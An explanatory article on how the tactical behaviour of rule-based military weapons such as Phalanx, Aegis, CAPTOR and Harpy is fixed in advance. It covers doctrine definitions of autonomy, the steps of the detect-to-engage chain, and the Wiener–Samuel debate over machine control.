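# Preprogrammed Military Robots: How Their Tactical Decisions Are Fixed in Advance

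## What a preprogrammed military robot is

A preprogrammed military robot is an armed machine that responds to its sensors according to rules people wrote or set before deploying it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US and British navies mount on ships, is a long-serving example. Once the crew switches it to automatic mode, it can fire at an anti-ship missile that gets past the ship's longer-range defences without anyone approving that particular shot. According to the US Department of Defense fact sheet *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, the system automatically searches for and detects targets, evaluates the threat, tracks and fires at the target, assesses whether it is destroyed, and then ceases fire. The crew can override the system manually, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

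Such engagements are short. US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2024) announced that on 30 January 2024 Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. A senior defence official confirmed to Navy Times that the ship had used its Phalanx gun (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). Lendon's CNN report, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, put the missile seconds from impact and the gun's rate of fire at up to 4,500 rounds a minute. The gun may not have fired in automatic mode, so the incident shows only how little time a crew may have.

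A tactical decision is a choice made within a single engagement, such as which target to engage, when to fire or whether to hold fire. Sending a ship to the Red Sea is a broader decision. In a preprogrammed robot, tactical decisions are determined by rules, which are instructions of the form "if this condition holds, do that". The condition refers to inputs, which are readings from the sensors, and usually also to the program's state, which is everything the program has stored at a given moment that can affect what it does next.

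A program is deterministic when the same starting state and the same inputs always give the same output. Suppose a gun fires at any object within 2,000 metres that is closing faster than 200 metres per second, and its radar measures only distance. The radar reports an object at 1,500 metres. If the stored reading from one second earlier is 1,800 metres, the object is closing at 300 metres per second and the gun fires. If the stored reading is 1,550 metres, the object is closing at 50 metres per second and the gun does not fire. The gun's program is deterministic even though a reading of 1,500 metres can lead to either result, because the stored reading is part of its starting state.

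Weapons that act on their own sensor readings are older than the digital computer. Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, traces the American line to the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that entered combat in May 1943 and used underwater microphones to home in on German U-boats. A radar-guided anti-ship glide bomb, the Bat, followed in 1945. Kamikaze raids off Okinawa that year, and then the threat of atomic air attack on the United States, pushed the US military to automate air defence. From the late 1950s, a computer network called SAGE combined reports from scattered radars into a running record, or track, of each detected object and showed operators which defences could reach it. People still ordered the engagement, although SAGE later sent updates straight to the weapons. The US Navy tested the Phalanx at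 sea in 1977 and fielded CAPTOR, a mine that launches a torpedo, in 1979. In the 1980s, the Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Aegis system brought automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm human operators. Over four decades, automation had spread from steering a weapon onto a target that a person had picked to picking the target.

### Automated and autonomous in British doctrine

By 2010 companies and academics were using "automated" and "autonomous" interchangeably, sometimes for the same aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence tried to separate the two words in Joint Doctrine Note 3/10, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010). It defined an automated system as one programmed to "logically follow a pre-defined set of rules" in response to sensor readings to reach an outcome. It added that knowing the rules makes the output predictable, though one would also need to know at least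 the inputs and the system's state.

An autonomous system, by contrast, is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It uses that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose among several courses of action, then acts to bring about a desired state of affairs without depending on human oversight. Under this definition, its overall activity will be predictable, though its individual actions may not be. This is a demanding standard because the system must understand the purpose of an order. An officer ordered to keep a convoy safe, for example, can work out that a drifting fishing boat needs a warning and a tow. A robot that follows preset rules has no access to that purpose and can only apply the conditions its programmers attached to speed, distance or heading.

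The ministry concluded explicitly that complexity alone never makes a machine autonomous. It expected manufacturers to describe many systems with very complex control rules as autonomous, but it considered such a system only automated if someone could show that it followed pre-written instructions and lacked a human level of situational understanding. By this standard, no unmanned aircraft in service or in development in 2010 was autonomous. The ministry also had a legal motive for the distinction. It had procedures for clearing automated systems for military use, and it expected difficulty in clearing machines whose actions might be hard to predict reliably.

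Another doctrine note superseded the 2010 note in 2011 and was itself replaced by the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), which the ministry has since archived. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* kept both definitions almost word for word. It gave the Phalanx as an example of an automated weapon and noted that a person always sets the parameters of an automatic mode. It also said that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were unlikely in the near future.

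Critics thought this set the bar for "autonomous" too high to be useful. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by the campaign group Article 36, argued that a definition set so far in the technological future let ministers renounce autonomous weapons without limiting anything the country might actually build. A House of Lords committee had already asked for a definition the same as or similar to the one used elsewhere, and the government turned down requests from members of parliament to change its own. *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, which Tom Watts submitted to a parliamentary inquiry in 2023, objected that the standard might be unattainable and that its difference from other states' definitions made it harder for Britain to lead international debates.

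The criticism is hard to answer as a point about policy, because a promise not to build a kind of machine that has no existing examples doesn't restrain anyone. It is a weaker objection to the definition as a description, since a Phalanx doesn't understand the reasons for its rules, whatever we call it.

British usage later loosened. A 2018 ministry concept note, *Human-Machine Teaming*, repeated the official definition but placed it among ethical and legal uses of the word "autonomous". The note accepted that in technical contexts even a simple mechanical device might count as autonomous, and it found the term more useful for describing a relative capability to accomplish a task. Article 36 welcomed this as a subtle shift but noted that it did not replace the old definition. By 2022 policy emphasised what people do, and the government opposed systems that would operate without "meaningful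 and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle" (quoted in Watts).

### Definitions by function

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Neither definition requires the weapon to understand anything or use a particular kind of software, so a machine that follows very simple rules can qualify.

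The CAPTOR mine selected its own target. According to Work, crews anchored it in deep water and activated it, after which it needed no further human oversight. It had an upward-looking sonar and an engagement logic that excluded surface ships and matched one type of acoustic signature. If it detected a hostile submarine in wartime, it would release its torpedo. CAPTOR is fairly crude automation by the British criterion but an autonomous weapon by the American one, because nobody had designated the submarine beforehand. The Fido torpedo also homed in on sound, but a person had selected the U-boat before releasing the torpedo, and the Department of Defense classes such weapons as semi-autonomous.

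A Phalanx in automatic mode is both "automated" and, in the functional sense, an "autonomous weapon". The two terms are compatible because the first describes how a machine arrives at its response and the second describes which steps it completes without a person.

The functional approach has also prevailed in the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems. In early September 2026 a group of government experts adopted by consensus a description of these systems. Aurel Sari examines its wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The description covers weapons and technological components that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries were behind the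 text.

Sari thinks that the word "capable" widens the scope considerably. Read literally, it might cover a gun whose crew has left the automatic mode off. The reference to loss of life suggests a narrower scope, since a Phalanx that destroys a missile kills nobody, although the same gun can engage low-flying aircraft, which may have crews. The question has no legal force yet. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a conference of the parties in November 2026 did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it.

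### Written rules, frozen models and field learning

Some systems fit neither of the two British definitions. For example, a program that has learned to recognise tanks from thousands of labelled photographs neither follows rules that a person wrote nor understands a commander's intent. Classifying such a program depends on where its responses come from and when they stop changing.

In a machine with written rules, people specified the conditions and the responses, including the numerical thresholds. The made-up gun with thresholds of 2,000 metres and 200 metres per second is an example.

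A frozen model is a learning system whose training has stopped. During training, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs fit a set of examples. The developers then fix those numbers and install the model, so its responses no longer change in use, even though nobody wrote them by hand.

Field learning is learning that continues after deployment, so what a machine encounters on one mission changes how it responds on the next. The machine's designers fix the procedure for changing its responses, but they don't fix the later responses themselves.

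In the strict sense, a military robot is preprogrammed only if people wrote the rules it follows. A frozen model's responses are also fixed before deployment, but a training procedure produced them, not a human author. Determinism does not distinguish these two kinds of program from one that keeps learning in the field, because all three can be deterministic. The numbers a program learns in the field become part of its state, and the same state and inputs can still produce the same output every time.

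A single weapon may also mix the classes. For example, a hand-written rule might permit fire only inside a marked area, and only when a learned model, such as a frozen image classifier, reports a tank with a score above 0.9. Work describes American target-recognition algorithms that compare a possible target with a library of approved ones and withhold the attack if nothing matches. Such a library could belong to either class, depending on whether people specified the target signatures by hand or a training procedure derived them from data.

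### Fixing the rule and fixing the outcome

It is easy to slide from the claim that programmers fixed a robot's responses in advance to the claim that they fixed in advance what it did. The slide is a mistake, and a little notation shows where it goes wrong. Let *x* be the input at one moment, *s* the state and *f* the program, so that

output = *f*(*s*, *x*).

The programmers choose *f* and the program's starting state. The readings, *x*, come from the robot's surroundings, and each one may also change the program's state before the next arrives. Whether the robot fires depends on *f*, the starting state and the readings so far. A gun can therefore fire on Monday and not on Tuesday with the same code, because the readings are different.

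CAPTOR's designers decided which kind of acoustic signature would release the torpedo, but not which submarine, if any, would pass over the mine. That depended partly on the crew that laid the mine and partly on the submarine's captain. The mine itself had no latitude if its program was deterministic, because a given state and set of readings could then produce only one output.

The American military has cancelled at least one weapon over this difference. Engineers developed the LOCAAS munition after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and attack any object whose signature matched its library of approved targets. Tests succeeded, but the Department of Defense never fielded it, Work reports, because its leaders judged the risk of unintended engagements too high, especially as the search area expanded or the mission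 grew longer. Under the same rule, a munition that searches a larger area encounters more objects, and some of them may resemble a launcher without being one.

The gap narrows where people can control what the sensors are likely to detect. Work rates the risk of an unintended engagement by CAPTOR as extremely low, partly because of the mine's logic. The risk was also low because there were no civilian objects at the depths where the mine operated, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and stayed out of them.

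## How a rule-based robot gets from a sensor reading to a shot

The firing rule in a weapon such as the CAPTOR mine uses numbers that earlier parts of the program have computed from the sensor readings, following rules of their own. The American military calls the full series of steps a "detect-to-engage" sequence or, as Work notes, a "kill chain". Lists of the steps vary. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for the manuals of ships' combat systems, groups them as detection and entry, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapon pairing, and engagement and engagement assessment. A slightly finer division shows more clearly what people decide in advance at each step.

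| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What people fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Raw sensor signal | Separate detections, each with a position and a time | How strong a signal must be to count |
| Tracking | Detections from successive scans | A track with position, speed and heading | How to match new detections to old tracks, and when to drop a track |
| Classification | The track and any other signals from the object | A label, such as "missile" or "friendly aircraft" | The labels and the features that earn them |
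| Rule check | The labelled track | Permission to engage, or none | The conditions and thresholds |
| Ranking | All tracks with permission | An ordered list | The measure of urgency |
| Firing | The track at the top of the list | Aim and a command to fire | The firing range and the directions in which the gun must not shoot |
| Assessment | Sensor readings during and after firing | A verdict of "destroyed" or "still a threat" | The signs that count as destruction |

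A radar receives echoes from waves, rain and birds as well as from missiles, so its program discards any echo weaker than a set threshold. Later rules cannot recover a discarded echo. Setting the threshold low produces false detections, but raising it delays the detection of small missiles.

Tracking turns separate detections into the history of one object. Suppose a track puts a missile at 6,000 metres, closing at 300 metres per second, and the radar looks again one second later. The program predicts a range of 5,700 metres and searches near that point for a new detection. If it finds one at 5,680 metres, it has to reconcile the prediction with the measurement, since both contain errors. A simple method is

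new estimate = prediction + *k* × (measurement − prediction),

where *k* is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With *k* = 0.5 the new estimate is 5,690 metres. A larger *k* makes the track follow a swerving missile sooner, but it also lets through more of the radar's random error. A detection at 4,900 metres would lie too far from the prediction, and the program would open a second track for it.

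Even a good track is slightly out of date. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran the US programme for missile defence from Aegis ships, said in the Center for Strategic and International Studies interview *Maritime Security Dialogue* that a target has moved by the time its position appears on a screen. His engineers therefore keep an "error budget" covering the ship's own position, the radar beams, the interceptor's flight and the target's next position. A target travelling at 600 metres per second moves 60 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

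Classification is harder, because sensors often cannot measure the property that matters. A radar can measure speed and heading but not hostile intent. Designers therefore use a proxy, a measurable feature used in its place. For example, the robot may treat a fast, low, inbound track as a missile attacking the ship. Friendly aircraft can carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a transponder can break and a civilian airliner has no military codes to send.

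The rule check determines which objects the robot may shoot, and the ranking determines the order in which it shoots them. The gun will not fire at an object that fails the rule check, even if there are no other targets. If an object passes, a low rank only delays the shot until the gun has dealt with the higher-ranked targets. Designers who want to protect something therefore need to exclude it at the rule check.

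Once a track reaches the top of the list, the program aims at the point where the shells and the target should meet. After firing, it assesses the result and returns to an earlier step, either to keep firing or to take the next track. A fast system repeats this loop many times in one engagement.

### How programmers write the rules

The most direct format is the if-then rule. Here is one for an imaginary gun, with invented thresholds:

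```
IF   the object is approaching
AND  its speed is above 250 m/s
AND  its range is below 5 km
AND  it is due to pass within 300 m
AND  it has sent no valid friendly reply
THEN add it to the engagement list
```

The rule takes effect only when every condition holds, so one wrong reading can put an object on the list or keep it off.

Two rules can apply at once and conflict. For example, the gun might also have a rule that reads "if the barrel points at the ship's own mast, hold fire". When a missile approaches from behind the mast, this rule conflicts with the rule to engage. The simplest solution is for the program to go down the list and act on the first rule whose conditions hold, but if the engagement rule comes first, the gun shoots through the mast. Designers can instead give each rule a priority number, or let the more specific rule win, so that an exception for one narrow sector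 overrides a general permission. A veto is safer for prohibitions, because a single hold-fire rule then blocks the shot no matter how many other rules permit it. The Phalanx has a prohibition of this type. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, reports that both software and mechanical stops keep the gun from firing into the ship's structure.

The program contains both the rules and a method for settling conflicts between them. Two guns with the same rules but different methods can respond to the same target in opposite ways. Adding rules also quickly increases the number of pairs that might conflict and need checking, and 20 rules make 190 pairs.

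A finite state machine reduces the problem by dividing the program into modes, only one of which is active at a time. (Engineers call the modes "states", but a program's state in the wider sense also includes its tracks, clocks and settings.) Each mode has its own short list of rules, some of which switch the program to another mode. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and never used in combat, makes a good illustration. A crew fired it along a bearing toward a ship at an estimated range, as Work describes, and if it reached the end of that flight without detecting a target, it began a radar search. In outline, with a time limit added:

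```
FLY OUT:  target detected     -> ATTACK
          end of leg reached  -> SEARCH
SEARCH:   target detected     -> ATTACK
          time limit reached  -> STOP
```

The search pattern had to cover the area the ship could have reached at maximum speed since the launch. If the ship could travel at 30 knots and the missile flew for 20 minutes, that area was a circle with a radius of about 18.5 kilometres. Doubling the flight time would double the radius and quadruple the area. The designers could fix this calculation years in advance, but where the missile actually searched depended on the crew's estimate and the time since launch.

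State machines become awkward as they grow, since ten modes can have up to 90 transitions between them. A behaviour tree, which video-game developers popularised and roboticists adopted, arranges the same choices in a hierarchy. The program runs through this hierarchy from the top many times a second. A "sequence" carries out its items in order and stops if one fails. A "fallback" tries its items in order and stops when one succeeds or is still under way.

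```
FALLBACK
  SEQUENCE: hold-fire order in force? -> keep gun silent
  SEQUENCE: track on engagement list? -> aim -> in range? -> fire
  search for new objects
```

Here the hold-fire branch comes first, so the program never reaches the firing branch below it while a hold-fire order is in force. A programmer could write the same behaviour as if-then rules or as a state machine. In practice, these versions differ in how easily another person can read them and find mistakes.

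### Three tracks and one missing reply

The imaginary gun's rule requires a prediction of how close an object will pass. If **r** is the object's position relative to the gun and **v** is its velocity, then on a straight course it will be closest after

*t* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

seconds, at a distance of |**r** + *t***v**|. A positive *t* means that the object is approaching. The gun engages tracks that satisfy the whole rule in order of arrival time, shortest first. For objects heading almost straight at the gun, range divided by speed is a close enough estimate of that time.

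Three objects are approaching, and all of them are due to pass within 300 metres. The figures are as invented as the thresholds.

| Track | Range | Speed | Arrival time | Friendly reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 km | 300 m/s | 15 s | None |
| B | 4.8 km | 600 m/s | 8 s | None |
| C, a friendly jet | 3 km | 280 m/s | 10.7 s | Yes, if its transponder works |

As long as C's transponder works, C fails the last condition and is not ranked. The gun engages B and then A because B is twice as fast as A, even though B is the farthest away.

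Now suppose C's transponder fails. The jet is inside 5 kilometres, faster than 250 metres per second and close to the gun's position, so it now satisfies every condition. The order becomes B, C, A. Only one item in the input *x* has changed, and the rules and thresholds are the same.

The fault also endangers the people the gun is protecting. If the gun needs four seconds for each target, it would normally finish with A after eight seconds, seven seconds before A arrives. With C on the list, it finishes with A after twelve seconds, only three seconds before A arrives. The order will stay the same unless one of the objects changes speed or course, because all three arrival times shrink by one second every second. If the jet's pilot slowed to 240 metres per second, C would drop off the list even though its transponder was still dead.

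### The Phalanx gun

The real Phalanx does not recognise IFF signals, according to NavWeaps, so even when C's transponder worked, it would not protect the jet from a Phalanx in automatic mode. The "threat logic" in the gun's software depends on movement instead. It discards any object whose range is increasing, then uses the object's heading and speed to work out whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship. Finally, the speed has to fall between a minimum and a maximum, both of which the operator can adjust by hand.

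The manoeuvre test is broader than the imaginary gun's 300-metre rule. That makes sense for a defence against missiles, because a missile on course to miss can still turn toward the ship late in its flight. But an aircraft may also meet the test merely because it could turn toward the ship, whatever its pilot intends.

The gun carries two radars. The search radar turns 90 times a minute, so it looks in any one direction every two-thirds of a second, and a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 200 metres between looks. The search radar picks up a target at ten nautical miles, and the software starts a track and compares it with the threat logic. At about five miles the second radar, which controls the gun, locks on. The gun opens fire at about two miles. A missile at that speed is roughly 60, 30 and 12 seconds from impact at these three points. The two-mile figure is probably imprecise,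 since NavWeaps lists the maximum effective range of one standard round as only 1,490 metres.

During firing, the tracking radar follows both the missile and the outgoing shells. The software measures the gap between them and moves the gun to close it, a method called closed-loop spotting. The third shell is usually on target. Because the rule corrects whatever error the radar measures, the designers did not need to foresee every gust of wind or worn barrel.

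The software infers that a target is destroyed if it vanishes from the radar, or if its speed and direction change abruptly as its airframe breaks up. The gun then moves to the next threat, and the software can process up to six at a time. If the software were slow to recognize a destroyed target, the gun would waste limited ammunition. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a public fact file, lists a magazine of 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of continuous fire at the full rate. The class of target affects how fast the gun fires as well as whether it fires, with the rate falling from 4,500 to 3,000 rounds a minute against small boats and similar threats.

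The crew chooses how much of this sequence runs automatically. In manual mode the program still identifies the threat and displays a recommendation to fire, but an operator fires the gun. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, says that humans normally do the targeting with such guns and that the automatic mode is for attacks too large for an operator to handle. Both modes can use the same detection, tracking and threat logic, and the important difference is whether an operator or the program fires the gun.

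### Doctrine settings on Aegis ships

A Phalanx controls one gun, while the Aegis combat system coordinates radars, missiles and other weapons across a whole ship. The US Navy first deployed Aegis on the cruiser USS Ticonderoga in 1983. Its main radar can search, track targets and guide missiles at the same time, and can follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

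According to *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), Aegis computers merge data from several sensors into a single track file. Operators select a weapon, and the weapon control system calculates when to fire and where the missile should meet its target. The ship then fires, and radar helps guide the missile. A person therefore makes a choice between the track and the shot, although Aegis also has an automatic mode for mass raids. Watermolen adds that machine learning now helps filter noise out of the radar data. Part of the detection step may therefore no longer follow hand-written rules.

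The crew also shapes the automatic responses through doctrine settings, which are rules or thresholds that it enters before or during a mission. (Here "doctrine" means instructions to a computer, unlike the British doctrine notes, which are publications for people.) The Navy's specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, is not limited to Aegis. It describes "manual insertion of resource management doctrine into the combat system" as a way to adjust and select the system's automated reactions to threats and to the tactical environment. It also requires the manuals to give crews information for developing their own ship's doctrine, and to describe what the system can do in manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation.

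An invented setting might look like this:

```
IF   the track is inbound from between west and northwest
AND  its speed is above 400 m/s
AND  its altitude is below 50 m
AND  it has sent no valid friendly reply
THEN engage automatically
```

An officer who knows that friendly aircraft will return from the northwest that afternoon could narrow the sector or change the last line to "alert the operator" without changing the underlying code. Settings can control more than permission to fire. The requirements for one US Navy self-defence program called for doctrine to determine which weapon to use and how many missiles to fire in a salvo, taking account of the rules of engagement, the ship's readiness and the weapons loaded.

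When a robot has doctrine settings, its programmers and the officers who enter those settings jointly fix its tactics, though the two groups may never have met. In the notation *f*(*s*, *x*), the code that applies a setting is part of *f*, and the setting is part of the stored state *s*. Two ships with identical software could therefore respond differently to identical readings because their officers had entered different settings. Both responses would still be preprogrammed, since people chose the code and the settings before the track appeared.

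### A munition that seeks radars

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area while it searches for a target. Horowitz describes it as a cruise missile that detects and destroys a certain type of radar, and says it is arguably a fully autonomous weapon that already exists. The crew launches it without choosing a particular radar to attack.

A weapon that homes in on radar can need only a few steps between sensor reading and attack, because an active radar emits signals the weapon can detect. A receiver measures the incoming pulses, and the program compares features such as their frequency and spacing with a stored list. An invented entry might accept any signal between 2.9 and 3.1 gigahertz with pulses between 0.9 and 1.1 milliseconds apart. If the signal matches, the program marks its source as a target and steers the weapon toward it. The designers also have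 to write a rule for what happens if the crew switches the radar off during the attack. The program might send the weapon to the radar's last known position or have it search again, and this choice would greatly affect where the warhead ends up.

The list identifies a type of transmitter and contains nothing about its surroundings. Horowitz points out that the Harpy will destroy its target whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school. He also argues that the weapon is not inherently unpredictable, because it does not run a complicated algorithm. Both points follow from how few conditions the rule has. It is easy to predict which signals will trigger an attack, but the rule has no condition that would stop one because of the building under the radar.

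Limits on where and how long the weapon searches have to cover some of the situations that the program's conditions do not. Work reports that American autonomous weapons are restricted in how large an area they search and for how long. US policy also requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time its commander intended, or else break off or seek further input from an operator. A commander who confines the search to a stretch of desert makes it very unlikely that the weapon will encounter a school, even if the program has no condition about schools.

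### Written tactics on a large scale

The weapons described so far use few tactical rules, at least in public accounts. They need few because their jobs are narrow, but a rule-based program can hold many more. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States built TacAir-Soar, a program that flew simulated military aircraft in training exercises. It never controlled a real weapon, but it shows how much tactical behaviour people can write out by hand.

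*Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar, a program for simulated pilots with more than 5,000 rules, could carry out most of the missions the US military flew in fixed-wing aircraft. The simulated pilots tracked the situation around them, coordinated with people and other simulated forces, and accepted new orders in flight.

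A flat list of several thousand rules would be nearly impossible to manage, since 5,000 rules make about 12.5 million pairs that could interact. TacAir-Soar organised its behaviour around goals and smaller goals within them. To intercept an enemy aircraft, a pilot might first need to get within missile range, which might require turning and climbing. Rules about launching a missile matter only once the pilot has reached that part of the task. In Soar, the general software framework underneath, some rules propose actions, others set preferences among them, and a fixed procedure then chooses. If one rule proposes pressing an attack and another proposes turning back because fuel is low, a further rule can give turning back the preference.

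The largest test came in 1997, in a continuous 48-hour operational training exercise called Synthetic Theater of War. TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft, making about 700 flights. In *Program Management of a Complex Simulation Program*, Dehncke and Brooks call the exercise the largest training simulation of its type, meaning one that represented vehicles and other units individually. They conclude that a single simulation could support training at every level from one vehicle or aircraft up to a joint task force. Dehncke managed the programme, so this is an insider's assessment, and it concerns the simulation as a whole more than the skill of its pilots. The flights are good evidence that written rules could keep a large and varied air operation going for two days, but much weaker evidence of how the simulated pilots would have fared against a determined human enemy. Earlier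 versions had, however, flown against expert human pilots in constrained simulated combat.

Under the British ministry's distinction between automated and autonomous systems, TacAir-Soar would count as automated, because people had written the rules it used to turn orders into goals and goals into manoeuvres. It still looks more like the ministry's autonomous system than a Phalanx does, since it pursued goals and accepted new orders in flight. Unlike a weapon at sea, its simulated pilots could receive information about an approaching jet without having to separate its echo from those of the waves, because the computers running the exercise generated the aircraft, the weather and the sensor data.

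## Why the behaviour is fixed before deployment

A rule-based robot can respond to a situation only by using instructions already in its program. When the imaginary gun's radar reports a jet that has sent no friendly reply, the program either follows an instruction for that case or falls back on a default. Somebody wrote that default in advance too, even if it tells the robot to stop and ask the operator. The same logic applies to any rule-based machine, including a washing machine.

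Logically, a rule only has to be in place when the sensor reading arrives. An Aegis crew, for example, can enter a new doctrine setting during a mission, and it will apply to the next track. But armed forces settle most of the rules months or years in advance, for practical reasons.

### Wiener and Samuel

In 1960, the journal *Science* published a dispute about what follows from the logical point. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. He thought people found this belief comforting because they inferred from it that a machine must always remain under its makers' control.

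Wiener accepted that people might in principle come to understand everything a machine does. But they might not understand it until after the machine had finished its task, even years after, when criticism would be too late to be useful. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls because he gets no information from his body about its position. Someone with a working off switch may likewise not know when to press it. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

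His other main evidence was a checkers program developed at IBM. It adjusted the weight it gave to different features of a position by reviewing past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat its programmer.

That person was Arthur Samuel, who replied in September. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are those its programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified, and that to believe otherwise was to believe in magic or to regard the human will as an illusion. He didn't soften later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on an earlier and calmer paper by Wiener, he wrote of Wiener's "later obsession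 with the dangers of automation".

Samuel is right about where the behaviour comes from in a machine with written rules. A CAPTOR mine cannot change its own criteria for what to sink. If it released its torpedo at the wrong vessel, investigators would look for a broken part, a coding error or an acoustic signature that somebody had specified too loosely.

Programmers put in the instructions, but the consequences follow whether or not anyone has worked them out, just as a person can write down the rules of chess without foreseeing every game. When the friendly jet's transponder failed, the imaginary gun's five conditions put the jet on the engagement list, though nobody had intended that. Calling the result a "subsidiary intention" of the programmer stretches the word "intention" too far. Samuel was explaining where the behaviour comes from, while Wiener was asking whether anyone would understand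 it in time, so both can be right.

Wiener's claim that machines outgrow their makers is weaker for preprogrammed machines, because his best example was a program that learned. He drew this distinction himself, writing that the simplest game-playing machines use fixed weights and that their play strikes opponents as rigid. He also thought that automata "of a non-learning character" were probably already in military use. His argument about speed applies fully to these machines. A sailor who sees a Phalanx turn toward the wrong aircraft may have a second or two to work out why and stop it. Wiener concluded that where people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they need to be sure beforehand that the purpose they have given it is the one they really want. This conclusion is compatible with Samuel's reply.

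### Short warnings and lost links

Wiener's problem of timing is easy to put into figures for a ship under attack. Radar cannot see far beyond the horizon, so a missile that skims the waves appears late. With a radar antenna 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, a standard formula gives a maximum detection range of

4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 27.6 kilometres.

A missile that takes 92 seconds to reach its target at 300 metres per second takes 31 seconds at 900 metres per second. Suppose six missiles arrive together and an officer needs ten seconds to judge each one. The officer can judge all six of the slower missiles in a minute and have half a minute left for shooting, but will have judged only three of the faster ones when all six hit.

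The human decision has to come before the weapon engages a target. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, identifies two such decisions in the use of a Phalanx. A commander authorises the gun to protect the ship, and an operator switches it to automatic mode. These are real decisions, but they concern a class of objects. The operator approves whatever passes the threat logic in the next few minutes without having seen any of it.

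This argument applies to little beyond last-ditch defence. A munition that circles over a desert for hours leaves ample time to consult someone, so letting it pick its own targets needs another justification, usually the radio link.

A remote pilot needs a radio link to receive images and send commands, and an enemy can jam it. Horowitz writes that the war between Russia and Ukraine showed how electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted systems, and that the US military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. He imagines a future air-to-air missile that searches for its target with a computer-vision program. Once a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has launched the missile, nobody can overrule it, so any remaining choices depend on what is already on board.

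A robot also needs a rule for losing its communications link. An armed drone might fly home, circle, continue toward a target that its operator had already chosen or search for a new one. The 2012 version of US Directive 3000.09 required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft to be designed not to select new targets when communications failed. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive also listed degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks among the causes of failure that could lead to unintended engagements. Jamming is therefore a reason to put rules on board, but it can also make them go wrong. An enemy who learns the rule for a lost link can trigger it by switching on a jammer.

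Because warning times are short and radio links can be jammed, the machine must carry its responses on board. These need not be hand-written rules, since a frozen model can also respond in a fraction of a second without a radio.

### Orders that every machine follows alike

An admiral who orders the fleet not to engage aircraft in a certain corridor wants the order to have the same effect on every ship. A written rule can do this, and changing the rule changes the whole fleet's behaviour.

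Officers also have legal duties that depend on the machine staying as they know it. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) says that those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement (a force's orders about when it may shoot). An officer can hardly apply these orders if a gun's conditions for firing have changed since the briefing.

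Anyone who can alter a weapon's hand-written thresholds after deployment can alter what it shoots at, so control over such changes is part of command. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum is mostly about AI bought from commercial suppliers, but the same concern applies to hand-written thresholds.

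Robots that behave identically also make the same mistakes. If 40 ships each encounter the same odd radar return, and a human crew would misjudge it 5% of the time, two crews would get it wrong on average. If the ships instead run identical deterministic programs that start in the same state and receive the same readings, either all 40 get it wrong or none does. The program may well make fewer mistakes on average, but a fleet that relies on it has no independent judgment to check it against.

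### Legal review of a weapon that can change

Testers need a robot to respond in war as it did in trials. If its program changes its own responses after the trials, the results no longer describe how the robot behaves. Lawyers who review the robot have the same problem.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own reviews. It does not have to publish them, and no international body checks them. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

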